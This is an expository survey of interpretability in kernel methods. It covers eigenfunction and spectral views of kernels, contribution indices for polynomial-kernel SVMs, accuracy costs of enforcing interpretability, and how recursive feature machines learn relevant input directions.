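An eigenfunction of a kernel is a function φ that keeps its shape when one averages it against the kernel. For a given distribution of inputs, the average of k(x, x')φ(x') over x' equals λφ(x), where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Mercer's theorem states that a continuous kernel on a closed, bounded set of inputs is a sum over its eigenfunctions:

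k(x, x') = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x') + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x') + …

The eigenvalues are positive and in decreasing order. Each eigenfunction has an average square of 1, and the product of two different ones averages to zero. The distribution must leave no part of the set empty. The theorem gives an explicit formula for the kernel's hidden features, with feature i equal to √λᵢφᵢ(x).

Kanagawa and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel for inputs between 0 and 1 whose functions take the same value at both ends:

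k(x, x') = 1 + 2[cos(2π(x − x')) + 2⁻²ˢcos(4π(x − x')) + 3⁻²ˢcos(6π(x − x')) + …]

For evenly distributed inputs, the kernel's eigenfunctions are a constant and the sine and cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles. A wave with m cycles has eigenvalue m⁻²ˢ, where s is a whole number that sets the smoothness. With s = 1 the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, and with s = 2 as 1, 1/16, 1/81.

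The eigenvalues also determine the penalty. A function with weight cᵢ on eigenfunction i has squared norm c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + …, so the same weight adds more to the norm when its component has a smaller eigenvalue.

### How the ridge shrinks each component

Let K be the kernel matrix, which holds the similarity of every pair of the n training examples, let y be the vector of labels and let ρ be the ridge. The fitted values of kernel ridge regression are K(K + ρI)⁻¹y. If y is an eigenvector of K, multiplying it by K only rescales it by its eigenvalue μ. The inverse then divides y by μ + ρ and K multiplies it by μ, so the fitted values are μ/(μ + ρ) times y. Any vector of labels is a sum of eigenvectors of K, and the model shrinks each one separately according to its eigenvalue.

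With eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1 and a ridge penalty of 1, the model keeps 91%, 50% and 9% of the corresponding components.

The earlier example with training inputs 0 and 1 works the same way. Its kernel matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.368 for the average of the two labels and 0.632 for their difference. With a ridge of 0.1, the model keeps 93% of the average and 86% of the difference. Labels of 0 and 1 therefore become fitted values of 0.03 and 0.90.

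This shrinkage protects the model from noise. Independent noise in the labels spreads evenly over all n components, while a smooth target is concentrated in the few with large eigenvalues, which the model mostly keeps. Shrinkage also determines which patterns the model learns first. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are roughly n times those in Mercer's theorem, so the model keeps half of component i once n reaches about ρ/λᵢ. For the periodic kernel with s = 1, learning a wave with ten cycles takes about 100 times as many examples as learning a wave with one, and with s = 2 it takes about 10,000 times as many. These figures are rough, because a small sample cannot distinguish fast waves from slow ones.

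The order in which the model learns the waves depends on the kernel and the inputs but not on the labels. If the label depends mainly on a fast wave, the model still learns the slow ones first.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) worked out this order for image data in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They studied kernels that do not change when both inputs are rotated together, such as the Gaussian kernel. On several image datasets, the eigenfunctions were close to Hermite polynomials of the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation in the inputs. The first three Hermite polynomials of a standardised component z are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. Each eigenvalue is roughly a product of the variances of the components involved, multiplied by a factor that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

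For example, take the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2σ²) with σ² = 10 and two principal components with variances 1 and 0.05. Up to a common factor, the eigenvalue is 0.1 for a straight line in the first component, 0.01 for a parabola in the first and 0.005 for a straight line in the second. The kernel therefore learns a parabola along the high-variance component before it learns a straight line along the low-variance one.

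Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for normally distributed inputs in two limiting cases, including very wide Gaussian kernels. On real images, it was accurate enough to predict test error at different sample sizes from only the input covariance and a polynomial decomposition of the target. Neural networks trained on the same kind of polynomials learned them in the same order. But the theory fitted simpler datasets less well, and it fitted tabular data less well than images. People most often want a readable model for tabular data, where the eigenfunctions may have no such simple description.

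### When a component means something to a person

Even a component with a short formula may mean little. A Hermite polynomial of a principal component is easy to write down, but on images the principal component itself mixes thousands of pixels. The components that people can use tend to have a meaning outside the model, as a yearly cycle does. (Koopman eigenfunctions, which describe how a system evolves over time, can have one too, because each has its own rate of growth or oscillation.)

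A component should also stay the same when the sample changes, but kernel eigenfunctions often don't. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that the same kernel has different eigenfunctions and eigenvalues under different input distributions. Under the approximation of Karkada and colleagues, replacing normal inputs with uniform ones turns the Hermite polynomials into Legendre polynomials. Two hospitals with different patient populations could use the same kernel to predict the same disease and still have to interpret their models through different components.

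Equal eigenvalues cause a further ambiguity. In the periodic kernel, the sine and cosine with m cycles have the same eigenvalue, so a shifted pair of waves is an equally valid choice of eigenfunctions. A pattern with weights 3 and 4 on the sine and cosine is a single wave with weight 5, and moving the starting point of the cycle can change the weights to 5 and 0. The combined weight at each frequency is therefore meaningful, but its split between sine and cosine depends on the starting point.

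### Fixed bases and Bochner's theorem

The alternative is to choose the components in advance. Fourier frequencies suit inputs with cycles, such as the time of day. Orthogonal polynomials separate a straight-line trend from curvature. Wavelets are short waves with a position and a scale, so one large weight can show where a signal jumps, while a Fourier expansion would need many frequencies to describe the same jump. (Wavelet scattering applies such filters repeatedly to images and sound.)

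For inputs that are 0 or 1, the counterpart of a wave is a parity function, as Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods*. The parity function of a set of inputs is 1 if an even number of them equal 1, and −1 otherwise. Write χ₁ and χ₂ for the parity functions of x₁ and x₂ alone, and χ₁₂ for that of the pair. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ from the previous section is then

0.75 − 0.75χ₁ − 0.25χ₂ + 0.25χ₁₂

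These are the constant, main effects and interaction found there by averaging. The squares of the last three weights are the variances of the effects. The spectral reading and the functional ANOVA are the same when the inputs are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

A fixed basis makes models from different samples comparable, but its components are orthogonal only under one particular distribution and overlap on other data. Karkada and colleagues ran into this problem with Hermite polynomials on real images, where small departures from normality made the simple method overestimate the weights of overlapping components. They had to re-orthogonalize the polynomials on the sample before measuring the weights.

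Bochner's theorem connects Fourier frequencies to kernels. It applies to shift-invariant kernels, which depend only on the difference x − x', and states that a continuous function of the difference is a kernel exactly when it is a mixture of waves with non-negative weights. If the function is also integrable, the weights form a density over frequencies, called the spectral density. The squared norm of a function f is then, up to a constant, the integral over all frequencies of

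|strength of f at that frequency|² / spectral density at that frequency

The spectral density plays the same role as the eigenvalues in Mercer's version. For the kernel exp(−(x − x')²), it is proportional to exp(−ω²/4) at frequency ω (in radians per unit of x). The penalty on a wave with frequency 6 is therefore about 3,000 times as large as on an equally strong wave with frequency 2. Matérn kernels, often used for rougher functions, have densities that fall only as a power of the frequency, so they penalise fast waves much less. Belis and colleagues describe such kernels as filters that suppress high frequencies.

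The penalty does not depend on the labels. Training determines the strength of f at each frequency. For a shift-invariant kernel on the whole real line, that strength is spread over a continuous range, so there is no short list of frequencies to read.

### Sparse expansions

A short list requires a finite basis in which most weights are exactly zero. Ridge shrinkage multiplies each weight by μ/(μ + ρ), which never makes a nonzero weight zero. The usual way to get exact zeros is to penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values (the ℓ₁ norm) instead of the sum of their squares.

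If the basis functions are orthonormal on the training data, the ℓ₁ penalty moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. With a threshold of 0.5, weights of 3, 0.8 and −0.2 become 2.5, 0.3 and 0. A squared penalty might multiply them all by two thirds, giving 2, 0.53 and −0.13. Kiruluta and colleagues cite compressed sensing, in which minimising the ℓ₁ norm can recover a signal exactly from relatively few measurements. Exact recovery requires suitable measurements and a signal that is sparse in the chosen basis. If the signal is not sparse in that basis, the model will keep many components or fit poorly.

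In *Fast and interpretable Support Vector Classification based on the truncated ANOVA decomposition* (2024), Akhalaya, Nestler and Potts used this penalty in support vector machines. Each of their basis functions is a product of one-input waves or wavelets and involves only a few inputs. With 20 inputs and ten non-constant functions for each, limiting the products to at most two inputs gives 19,201 basis functions, compared with 11²⁰ in the full product basis. They fit the weights with FISTA, an algorithm that alternates between reducing the training error and shrinking the weights as above. When the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, the basis is orthonormal, so the squared weights for each group of inputs add up to that group's variance, from which its Sobol index follows.

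On artificial and real datasets, Akhalaya and colleagues obtained better accuracy and clearer interpretations with the ℓ₁ penalty than with the squared one. Sparsity therefore did not reduce accuracy in that comparison, though both models were already restricted to low-order effects. The ℓ₁ model is no longer a standard kernel method, because the representer theorem requires a penalty on the RKHS norm, so the software has to solve for the basis weights directly.

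Akhalaya and colleagues warn that the fitted weights of any classifier of this kind need not approximate the underlying function's weights, even if the classifier is right everywhere, because the labels give only the function's sign.

### Contribution indices for polynomial kernels

One can also keep the ordinary support vector machine and choose a kernel whose features can be listed. *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) does this in a procedure called Orthogonal Representation Contribution Analysis (ORCA).

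The procedure starts with polynomials p₀, p₁, …, pₙ of one input, orthonormal under a fixed reference distribution. For the uniform distribution between −1 and 1, they are Legendre polynomials, beginning with p₀ = 1 and p₁(x) = √3x. The kernel for one input is p₀(x)p₀(z) + … + pₙ(x)pₙ(z), and the kernel for several inputs is the product of the kernels for each. Multiplying out this product gives one feature for each way of choosing one polynomial per input, so d inputs give (n + 1)ᵈ features. Six inputs with polynomials up to degree 5 give 46,656 features.

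After choosing the settings and training the classifier, the analyst computes the weight on each feature. The decision function is a sum of kernel terms with coefficients αᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 or −1, plus a constant bias. With m training examples, the weight on feature p is therefore α₁y₁p(x₁) + … + αₘyₘp(xₘ). These weights are exact, and computing them does not change the classifier. Because the features are orthonormal in the RKHS, the squared norm of the decision function without the bias equals the sum of the squared weights.

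Each feature has a total degree and an interaction order. For example, p₂(x₁)p₁(x₃) has degree 3 (2 + 1) and order 2 because it involves two inputs. The ORCA index for a given degree and order is the share of the squared norm from features with that combination. The analyst checks that the shares add up to 1, then plots them in a grid of degree against order. Summing over degree gives the share for each order, and vice versa.

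The last step gives each input two indices. The marginal index counts features that involve only that input, and the global index counts every feature that involves it. A feature with three inputs contributes to three global indices, so the global indices add up to the average interaction order instead of 1. Pairs of inputs also have their own indices.

### What the indices found

Soto-Larrosa and colleagues first tested ORCA on four problems with two inputs each. They generated the labels by splitting the values of a known formula at their median, and trained the same kind of classifier on 1,200 examples from each problem. The kernel used Legendre polynomials up to degree 2.

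| Formula behind the labels | Share of main effects | Share of interaction | Largest share by degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁(x₁) + 0.8p₁(x₂) | 81% | 19% | Degree 1: 81% |
| p₂(x₁) + 0.8p₁(x₂) | Over 99% | Under 1% | Degree 2: 61% |
| 0.8p₁(x₁) + 0.8p₁(x₂) + 0.8p₁(x₁)p₁(x₂) | 74% | 26% | Degree 1: 58% |
| p₁(x₁)p₁(x₂) | Under 1% | Over 99% | Degree 2: over 99% |

All four classifiers have 90% test accuracy only because of how the test sets were built. For each classifier, Soto-Larrosa and colleagues selected 500 points on each side of its boundary and assigned labels in a pattern that made exactly 10% of them wrong. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy does not determine a classifier's structure, but not that the four models predict equally well on naturally drawn data.

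In the first row, the formula has no interaction, yet 18.6% of the classifier's squared norm comes from an interaction, mostly at degree 3. This can happen because a classifier needs only the correct sign. For example, x₁(1 + 3x₂²) has the same sign as x₁ everywhere, but one sixth of its squared norm comes from an interaction, also of degree 3. The index therefore doesn't show that the two inputs interact in the labels.

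The second experiment varied the kernel and kept the data fixed. Five kernels were compared on separating two interleaved spirals, with 200 training points and 100 test points. All five used polynomials up to degree 8 but had different reference distributions. Four reached 97% accuracy and the fifth reached 99%, a difference of two test points. The interaction share ranged from 70% to 87%. The kernels represent the same 81-dimensional space of polynomials, so they differ only in how they measure the norm. The norm affects both which function training selects and how the index divides that function, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

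Rotating the spirals by 180 degrees nearly swaps the classes, so a well-fitted decision function is close to odd, meaning that its sign flips when both inputs change sign. With the three symmetric reference distributions, more than 98% of the squared norm was at odd degrees. With the two asymmetric ones, about 39% was at even degrees because their polynomials are neither odd nor even. Whether a reader finds the symmetry can therefore depend on the choice of basis.

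The real dataset was Vertebral Column, which has six measurements of the pelvis and lower spine for 310 patients. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues chose among 5,070 settings by cross-validation and tested the chosen model on 103 patients. Accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 68% for always predicting the larger class. Main effects accounted for 6% of the squared norm, pairwise interactions for 13%, and interactions of three or more inputs for 80%. The grade of spondylolisthesis (a slipped vertebra) had by far the largest global index, at 0.90. This makes sense, since 150 of the 210 abnormal patients had that condition.

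The 80% share is weaker evidence than it appears that the diagnosis depends on complicated interactions, because most of the available features are of that kind. The selected kernel has 728 non-constant features, of which 656 involve three or more inputs. If the squared norm were spread evenly over all of them, high-order interactions would have 90% of it and main effects would have 1.6%, so the classifier gives main effects almost four times their even share. The experiment did not include a classifier restricted to main effects or pairs, so it does not show whether the high-order terms improve accuracy.

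### Why a share of the norm is not a share of predictive effect

For most kernels, the norm gives disproportionate weight to components with small eigenvalues. Take the periodic kernel with s = 1 and a function that is the sum of a wave with one cycle and a ripple with ten cycles and one tenth the height. The ripple accounts for about 1% of the function's variance. But the squared norm divides each component's squared weight by its eigenvalue, which is 1/100 for the ripple, so the ripple contributes as much to the squared norm as the main wave does. A component that makes up half of the squared norm may therefore barely affect the predictions.

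ORCA avoids this distortion because all the eigenvalues of its kernel equal 1 under the reference distribution. Its shares are shares of variance, like Sobol indices, for a population whose inputs are independent and follow that distribution. As with the orthogonal additive kernel, the real population may be quite different. For example, few patients may lie near the ends of the range, where high-degree polynomials are often largest.

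A term's share of the variance would not equal its share of the accuracy, even if it were computed over the actual population, because a term can change the decision function's value without changing any predicted label. Measuring a term's effect on accuracy requires removing it, refitting the model and testing it again.

### Recovering coefficients for the original features

Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, describe a way to get one coefficient per input, instead of a list of components, from any kernel model with a ridge penalty. They look for coefficients γ such that Xγ equals the model's predictions, where X is the feature table, with one row per training example.

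An exact match is possible if there are at least as many features as training examples and X has full rank, meaning that no example's features are a weighted sum of the others'. A linear combination of the features can then reproduce any list of values for the training examples, including random ones, so an exact match does not show that the kernel model is linear. With more features than examples, many coefficient vectors give the same match, and the method's formula returns the shortest.

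The match is also limited to the training data. Groenen and Greenacre note that the linear formula and the kernel can give different predictions on new cases. They tested this by predicting the sugar content of apples from 255 spectral features, with 119 apples for training. The two versions had identical training errors, but the kernel predicted the test apples better on average across 100 random splits.

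When there are fewer features than examples, the method replaces the kernel matrix with its closest approximation of the form XAXᵀ, where A is a matrix fitted by least squares, and refits the model. The resulting model is linear in the features, with a penalty derived from the kernel. Groenen and Greenacre measure how close the approximation is by the "kernel accounted for", which is the sum of squared entries of the approximate matrix divided by the same sum for the original.

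They applied this to 975 samples of gut bacteria to predict Crohn's disease from the proportions of 48 bacterial groups. The median kernel accounted for was 0.749. The coefficients resembled those of ordinary logistic regression but were smaller and varied less between random splits. In both linear models, more *Dialister* predicted disease and more *Roseburia* predicted its absence.

The median test error was 16.3% for the Gaussian kernel, 20.0% for its linear version and 20.6% for logistic regression. The Gaussian kernel had the lowest error in all 100 splits. Using the linear version, which can be read through one coefficient per feature, raised the median error by 3.7 percentage points. The linear version kept three quarters of the kernel matrix by this measure, but only about a seventh of the kernel's advantage over logistic regression.

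## Mathematical results: when structure must cost accuracy

In the Crohn's disease example, the version of the kernel model with one coefficient per input made more errors than the original. Mathematical results can show when restricting the choice to readable models must reduce accuracy, and when it has no effect on accuracy or even improves it.

### Approximation error and estimation error

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) studies the effect of requiring a model to be interpretable, but does not define interpretability. Someone decides, before seeing the training data, which models in a large class count as interpretable. The learner then selects the model with the fewest training errors, either from the whole class (empirical risk minimisation) or from the interpretable models alone (constrained empirical risk minimisation).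 The analysis covers binary classification, and risk means the probability of misclassifying a new case.

The risk of the selected model has two parts. The approximation error is the lowest risk that any model in the class achieves. The estimation error is the rest, which arises because a learner with a limited sample may not select the best model in the class. Removing models from the class cannot reduce the approximation error, but it often reduces the estimation error because it leaves fewer models that fit the noise in the sample. The resulting loss of accuracy is the rise in approximation error minus the fall in estimation error.

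Suppose the approximation error is 0.08 for the whole class and 0.10 for the interpretable models. Suppose also that with n training examples the estimation errors are 0.06 and 0.02, respectively, and that both shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

| Training examples | Risk, whole class | Risk, interpretable models | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | −0.02 |
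| 4n | 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0 |
| 100n | 0.08 + 0.006 = 0.086 | 0.10 + 0.002 = 0.102 | 0.016 |

The same constraint lowers the error, leaves it unchanged or raises it, depending only on the amount of data. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that published reports of trade-offs do not contradict reports of gains from interpretable models.

The estimation error depends on the capacity of the class. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With m examples, the gap between training error and risk is at most of order √(VC dimension/m), with high probability, for every model in the class at once. The estimation error is at most twice the largest such gap. Once the examples far outnumber the VC dimension of the whole class, a constraint can remove almost no estimation error, and only the difference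 in approximation error matters.

A larger class can have a smaller estimation error than a smaller one. If some model in the whole class is nearly perfect, the class's estimation error can shrink like C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the capacity and m is the number of examples. Suppose there are 100,000 examples, and the capacity is 1,000 for the whole class and 100 for the interpretable models. If only the whole class contains a nearly perfect model, the rates are 0.01 for the whole class and about 0.03 for the interpretable models, so the whole class has both the smaller approximation error and the smaller estimation error.

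Kernel models fit this theory only loosely. A Gaussian kernel model can label any finite set of distinct inputs in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the capacity can still be small for the inputs that occur in practice, and the ridge penalty limits it further. An additive restriction may therefore reduce estimation error less than the large difference in the number of possible terms suggests. The theory also does not cover cases where an analyst rejects a fitted model because one of its curves looks implausible, since that judgement depends on the training data.

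### The cost in computation

A constraint can also make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. Such a rule is short enough to read, but unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, no algorithm can reliably find a low-error rule of this form in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

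The problem becomes tractable if the learner may express its answer differently. Any rule of this form is equivalent to a long list of conditions of the type "u or v or w", all of which must hold. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 64,000 such conditions, counting negations and different orders. If some short rule fits the data perfectly, an algorithm can quickly find a list that also does. However, the list may be far too long to read, and the guarantee requires roughly a hundred times as many examples.

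An additive kernel avoids this difficulty, because fitting it means solving the same linear equations as for any other kernel. The difficulty returns when the model must have only a few terms. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and there are about two billion ways to choose five of those pairs. Penalties such as the ℓ₁ norm avoid this search, but they do not always find the best five.

### A price for each step

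Interpretability comes in degrees. To capture this, *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) describes a model as the end of a path of small steps from a trivial model. In a linear model a step might change one coefficient, and in a decision tree it might add one split. The user chooses what counts as a step.

Their main example is predicting a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. In standardised units, the best linear model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Predicting the same age for everyone has an error of 2.04. A person who reads the model one coefficient at a time, starting with height, first sees 2.12 × height, which has an error of 1.13 on its own. Starting with weight gives −0.94 × weight, which has an error of 4.74. This is worse than ignoring both inputs, because the weight term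 alone predicts that heavier children are younger, when they are usually older.

The best first step instead uses a height coefficient of about 1.27, which lowers the error to 0.42. If that coefficient stays fixed, the best second step lowers the error only to 0.39. Requiring the best first step therefore raises the final error from 0.25 to 0.39.

Bertsimas and colleagues score a path by adding up the errors of its models, weighting the error at step k by γᵏ. A large γ favours paths with few steps, and a small γ favours paths whose early steps are accurate. For a given γ, they compute the models for which improving either the score or the final error would worsen the other. The curve through these models gives the price of interpretability.

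In this example, a good first step conflicts with a good final model because height and weight are correlated. If they were uncorrelated, the best first coefficient would also be the final one. Likewise, when the inputs are independent, adding a functional ANOVA term never changes the best choice of the earlier terms.

Bertsimas and colleagues calculate this price from error on the dataset used for fitting, where a more flexible model can never do worse. The price therefore measures how much each simplification worsens the fit, which is different from the accuracy cost. Their framework cannot detect a simplification that improves predictions on new cases.

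### Rashomon sets

The Rashomon set of a problem contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. On many datasets, very different models predict about equally well, so this set may be large. A large set is more likely to include a simple model, and if it does, choosing that model raises the error by at most the tolerance. Dziugaite and colleagues describe work by Semenova and Rudin that offers a theoretical tool for identifying problems with such a simple model. They describe these as problems where the rise in approximation error is small compared with the reduction in estimation error.

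The argument requires readable models to be spread densely enough through the larger class. If every model in the class has a readable neighbour that gives a different answer in at most 1% of cases, then so does the best model, and that neighbour's risk is at most one percentage point higher. Without some condition like this, a large set of near-perfect models may contain no readable one. For example, let the readable models be the additive ones and let the target be x₁x₂, where the two inputs are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The best additive model predicts 0 everywhere and has a mean squared error of 1, which is the whole variance of the target, so no near-perfect model is additive, however many there are.

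Even when a simple and accurate model exists, the argument gives no way to find it, and finding it may be as hard as in the example of the short rules.

### What additivity gains and loses

How much estimation error an additive structure saves depends on the number of inputs. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, quote the classical rate for functions of d inputs with smoothness α, which is roughly the number of derivatives. Reaching a root-mean-square error of ε takes about

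ε^−(2 + d/α)

examples. With 20 inputs and α = 2 the exponent is −12, so halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. For a curve in one input the exponent is −2.5, and halving the error takes less than six times as much. For a surface over two inputs it takes eight times as much.

An additive model turns one problem with many inputs into many problems with one input each. If the target is a sum of s smooth curves, the mean squared error is of order s·n^(−2α/(2α+1)) for n examples. The total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. If only s of the d inputs matter and nobody knows which, there are roughly (d/s)ˢ possible selections, and distinguishing between them adds a second term. For independent inputs and curves from one-input RKHSs of smoothness α, the standard rate for sparse additive models is

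s·n^(−2α/(2α+1)) + s·log(d/s)/n

Ignoring constants, with five relevant inputs, α = 2 and 10,000 examples, the first term is about 0.003. The second is 0.0015 with 100 candidate inputs and 0.004 with 10,000, so having a hundred times as many candidates raises the total by only about half.

If the target is not additive, an additive model's error has a floor that more data cannot lower. With independent inputs, this floor is the variance of the missing interactions. An additive model of x₁ + x₁x₂ cannot explain the 9% of the variance that comes from the interaction. For Lu and colleagues' test function, the unexplained share is 15%. Allowing pairwise terms removes the floor in both cases, and each term still depends on at most two inputs, which is why so many readable kernel models stop at pairs.

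Correlation between inputs can reduce the minimum error of an additive model. When the two inputs of x₁ + x₁x₂ agree 80% of the time, the best additive fit leaves about 4.5% of the variance unexplained, half as much as when the inputs are independent.

### Where fixed kernels fall behind networks

The more flexible kernel in these comparisons, a Gaussian kernel on all inputs, is also restricted, because its measure of similarity does not adapt to the labels. A neural network can learn which combinations of inputs matter. If the target is a single neuron, meaning a fixed curve applied to one weighted sum of d inputs, a network with one hidden neuron can learn it from about d log d examples. Ghorbani and colleagues cite proofs that the corresponding kernel methods still have substantial error at any sample size polynomial in d. This target is easy to read because it can be plotted as one curve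 against one weighted sum, so the fixed kernel is both less accurate and less readable than a model with the right structure.

On some image datasets, however, kernels perform almost as well as networks. Ghorbani and colleagues explain both observations with the spiked covariates model, in which the target depends on d₀ of the d input directions. The inputs have variance r² along each of these d₀ directions and variance 1 along each of the others. The kernel's performance depends on the effective dimension, which is the larger of d₀ and d/r².

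Kernel ridge regression provably needs about as many examples as the effective dimension raised to the power ℓ to learn the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. With fewer examples, it misses nearly all of that part. The theorem assumes a smooth kernel that does not change when both inputs are rotated together, inputs distributed uniformly over spheres, and a number of input variables that grows without limit.

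In their simulations d was 1,024 and d₀ was 16. Ignoring constants, the theorem gives these sample sizes for the quadratic part of the target:

| Variance r² along the relevant directions | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 128 | about 16,000 |
| 64 | 16 | about 250 |

In the last row, the kernel does as well as it would if the 16 relevant directions were known in advance. This agrees with Karkada and colleagues' finding that a kernel learns patterns along high-variance directions first. A fixed kernel loses little accuracy when the inputs vary most in the directions that determine the label, but it loses a lot when they don't.

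Ghorbani and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of the best network of a given width, and this bound depends on d₀ but not on d or r. Training may not find that network. In simulations, trained two-layer networks had much lower errors than kernels, and their errors depended less on r. The networks' errors still rose as r fell, which the theorem does not explain.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The coarse, low-frequency content of these pictures accounts for most of their variance and largely determines the label. On the original images, the kernel models and a two-layer network had similar accuracy. They then added noise to the fine detail of both training and test images, which spreads the variance over more directions without changing the coarse content. The kernel models' accuracy fell quickly, while the network's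 fell much less. In a second experiment, they replaced the coarse content with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so that the label depended on directions with less variance. The kernel models' accuracy again fell faster than the network's, both on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs.

These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism because they change the one property that matters in the theory. They do not show how often real data, especially tabular data, resemble the perturbed images more than the originals.

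### Recursive feature machines

A kernel method can also learn which directions matter. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the recursive feature machine (RFM), which gives the kernel an adjustable matrix M:

K(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

Here γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. At the start, M is the identity matrix and the distance is the ordinary one. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

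1. Fit a kernel regression f with the current M.
2. Compute the gradient ∇f at every training example and replace M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ.

The average in the second step is called the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Each diagonal entry is the mean squared slope of the prediction along one input, and each other entry is the mean product of the slopes along two inputs. The next round gives more weight to differences between cases along directions in which the predictions change quickly.

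The idea came from neural networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 121 classification tasks. For each layer, they compared the weight matrix multiplied by its transpose with the network's AGOP with respect to that layer's input. The median correlations were above 0.85. RFMs also did well on tabular benchmarks.

The AGOP is easy to calculate by hand for f = (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. Both partial derivatives are 2(x₁ + x₂), so all four entries of ∇f∇fᵀ equal 4(x₁ + x₂)². The average of (x₁ + x₂)² is 2, so every entry of the AGOP is 8. This matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 16, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0. With this matrix as M, the squared distance between two cases is 8 times the squared difference between their sums x₁ + x₂. Two cases with the same sum therefore count as identical, and the sum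 becomes the problem's only input.

The AGOP shows that the function depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, but not how it depends on it. The linear function 2√2(x₁ + x₂) has a slope of 2√2 along both inputs everywhere, so it has the same AGOP as the original function. So does −(x₁ + x₂)², which falls where the original rises. To see the shape, we have to plot the predictions against the sum, which works well for one or two important directions but not for ten.

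The functional ANOVA of the same function assigns 25% of the variance to each main effect and 50% to the interaction. A single curve over x₁ + x₂ is a shorter description, but the ANOVA shows the shape of each effect. If the inputs are age and blood pressure, a doctor may also find their sum harder to interpret than two curves and a surface.

One can compute the AGOP of any differentiable model, so for a neural network it is a post hoc explanation. In an RFM, the matrix is part of the kernel that makes the predictions, and in that sense the model is interpretable by construction. However, each prediction is still a sum over all the training examples, and the matrix accounts for only part of it.

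The AGOP can nevertheless reveal serious faults. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and it was right on 91% of test images. The AGOP indicated that the network relied on the eyes. Giving every test face the same lips reduced accuracy by less than 4%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27%.

### Proofs that learned kernels find the right inputs

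An RFM computes gradients from a model that may still be predicting badly, so it isn't obvious that the first round points in a useful direction. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, proved that it can. Their inputs are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and their main example is

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

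where only three of d inputs matter. With about d² examples, ordinary kernel ridge regression still misses the three-way interaction, which is a quarter of the variance. But the fitted function is already steeper along x₁, x₂ and x₃ than along other inputs, because each also has a straight-line effect, and that takes far fewer examples to detect.

The algorithm is a simplified RFM. It weights each input by its mean squared slope, adds a small constant so that no weight is zero, and fits the kernel again on fresh data. If every relevant input appears in the part of the target that the first fit can learn, the second fit learns the whole target as d grows.

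The algorithm can also find relevant inputs one after another. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the first round detects x₁ and x₂. Once the algorithm gives them more weight, it can detect x₃ through its interaction with them, and then x₄. The leap complexity of a target is the largest number of new inputs that any term introduces when the terms are in the most favourable order. It is 1 for this function and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone, which has no simpler term to start from. Zhu and colleagues prove that slightly more than d^(leap − ½) examples are enough if few inputs matter. A pure three-way interaction therefore takes far more examples to find than one that comes with main effects.

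For leap 1, this requirement is lower than in known results for neural networks by a factor of √d. For larger leaps, networks appear to need fewer examples by the same factor. In the paper's experiments, the kernel method usually beat networks and was at worst comparable. The theory assumes a new sample in every round, while the original RFM reuses the same data.

The relevant directions are often combinations of many inputs rather than single inputs. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) study targets that are polynomials in a few such combinations of d inputs. They fit ordinary kernel ridge regression once and take the leading eigenvectors of its AGOP. If the part of the target up to degree p involves all the relevant directions, slightly more than dᵖ examples are enough to recover them. Accurate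 prediction with the same kernel requires about d to the power of the target's full degree in examples. For a target of degree 4 whose linear and quadratic parts involve every relevant direction, recovering the directions therefore takes slightly more than d² examples, while accurate prediction takes about d⁴.

A readable summary of the important directions can therefore be correct while the model's predictions are poor. The proof again assumes that inputs are 1 or −1 and that no single input dominates the directions. Once the directions are known, an analyst can project the data onto them and fit a model in far fewer dimensions.

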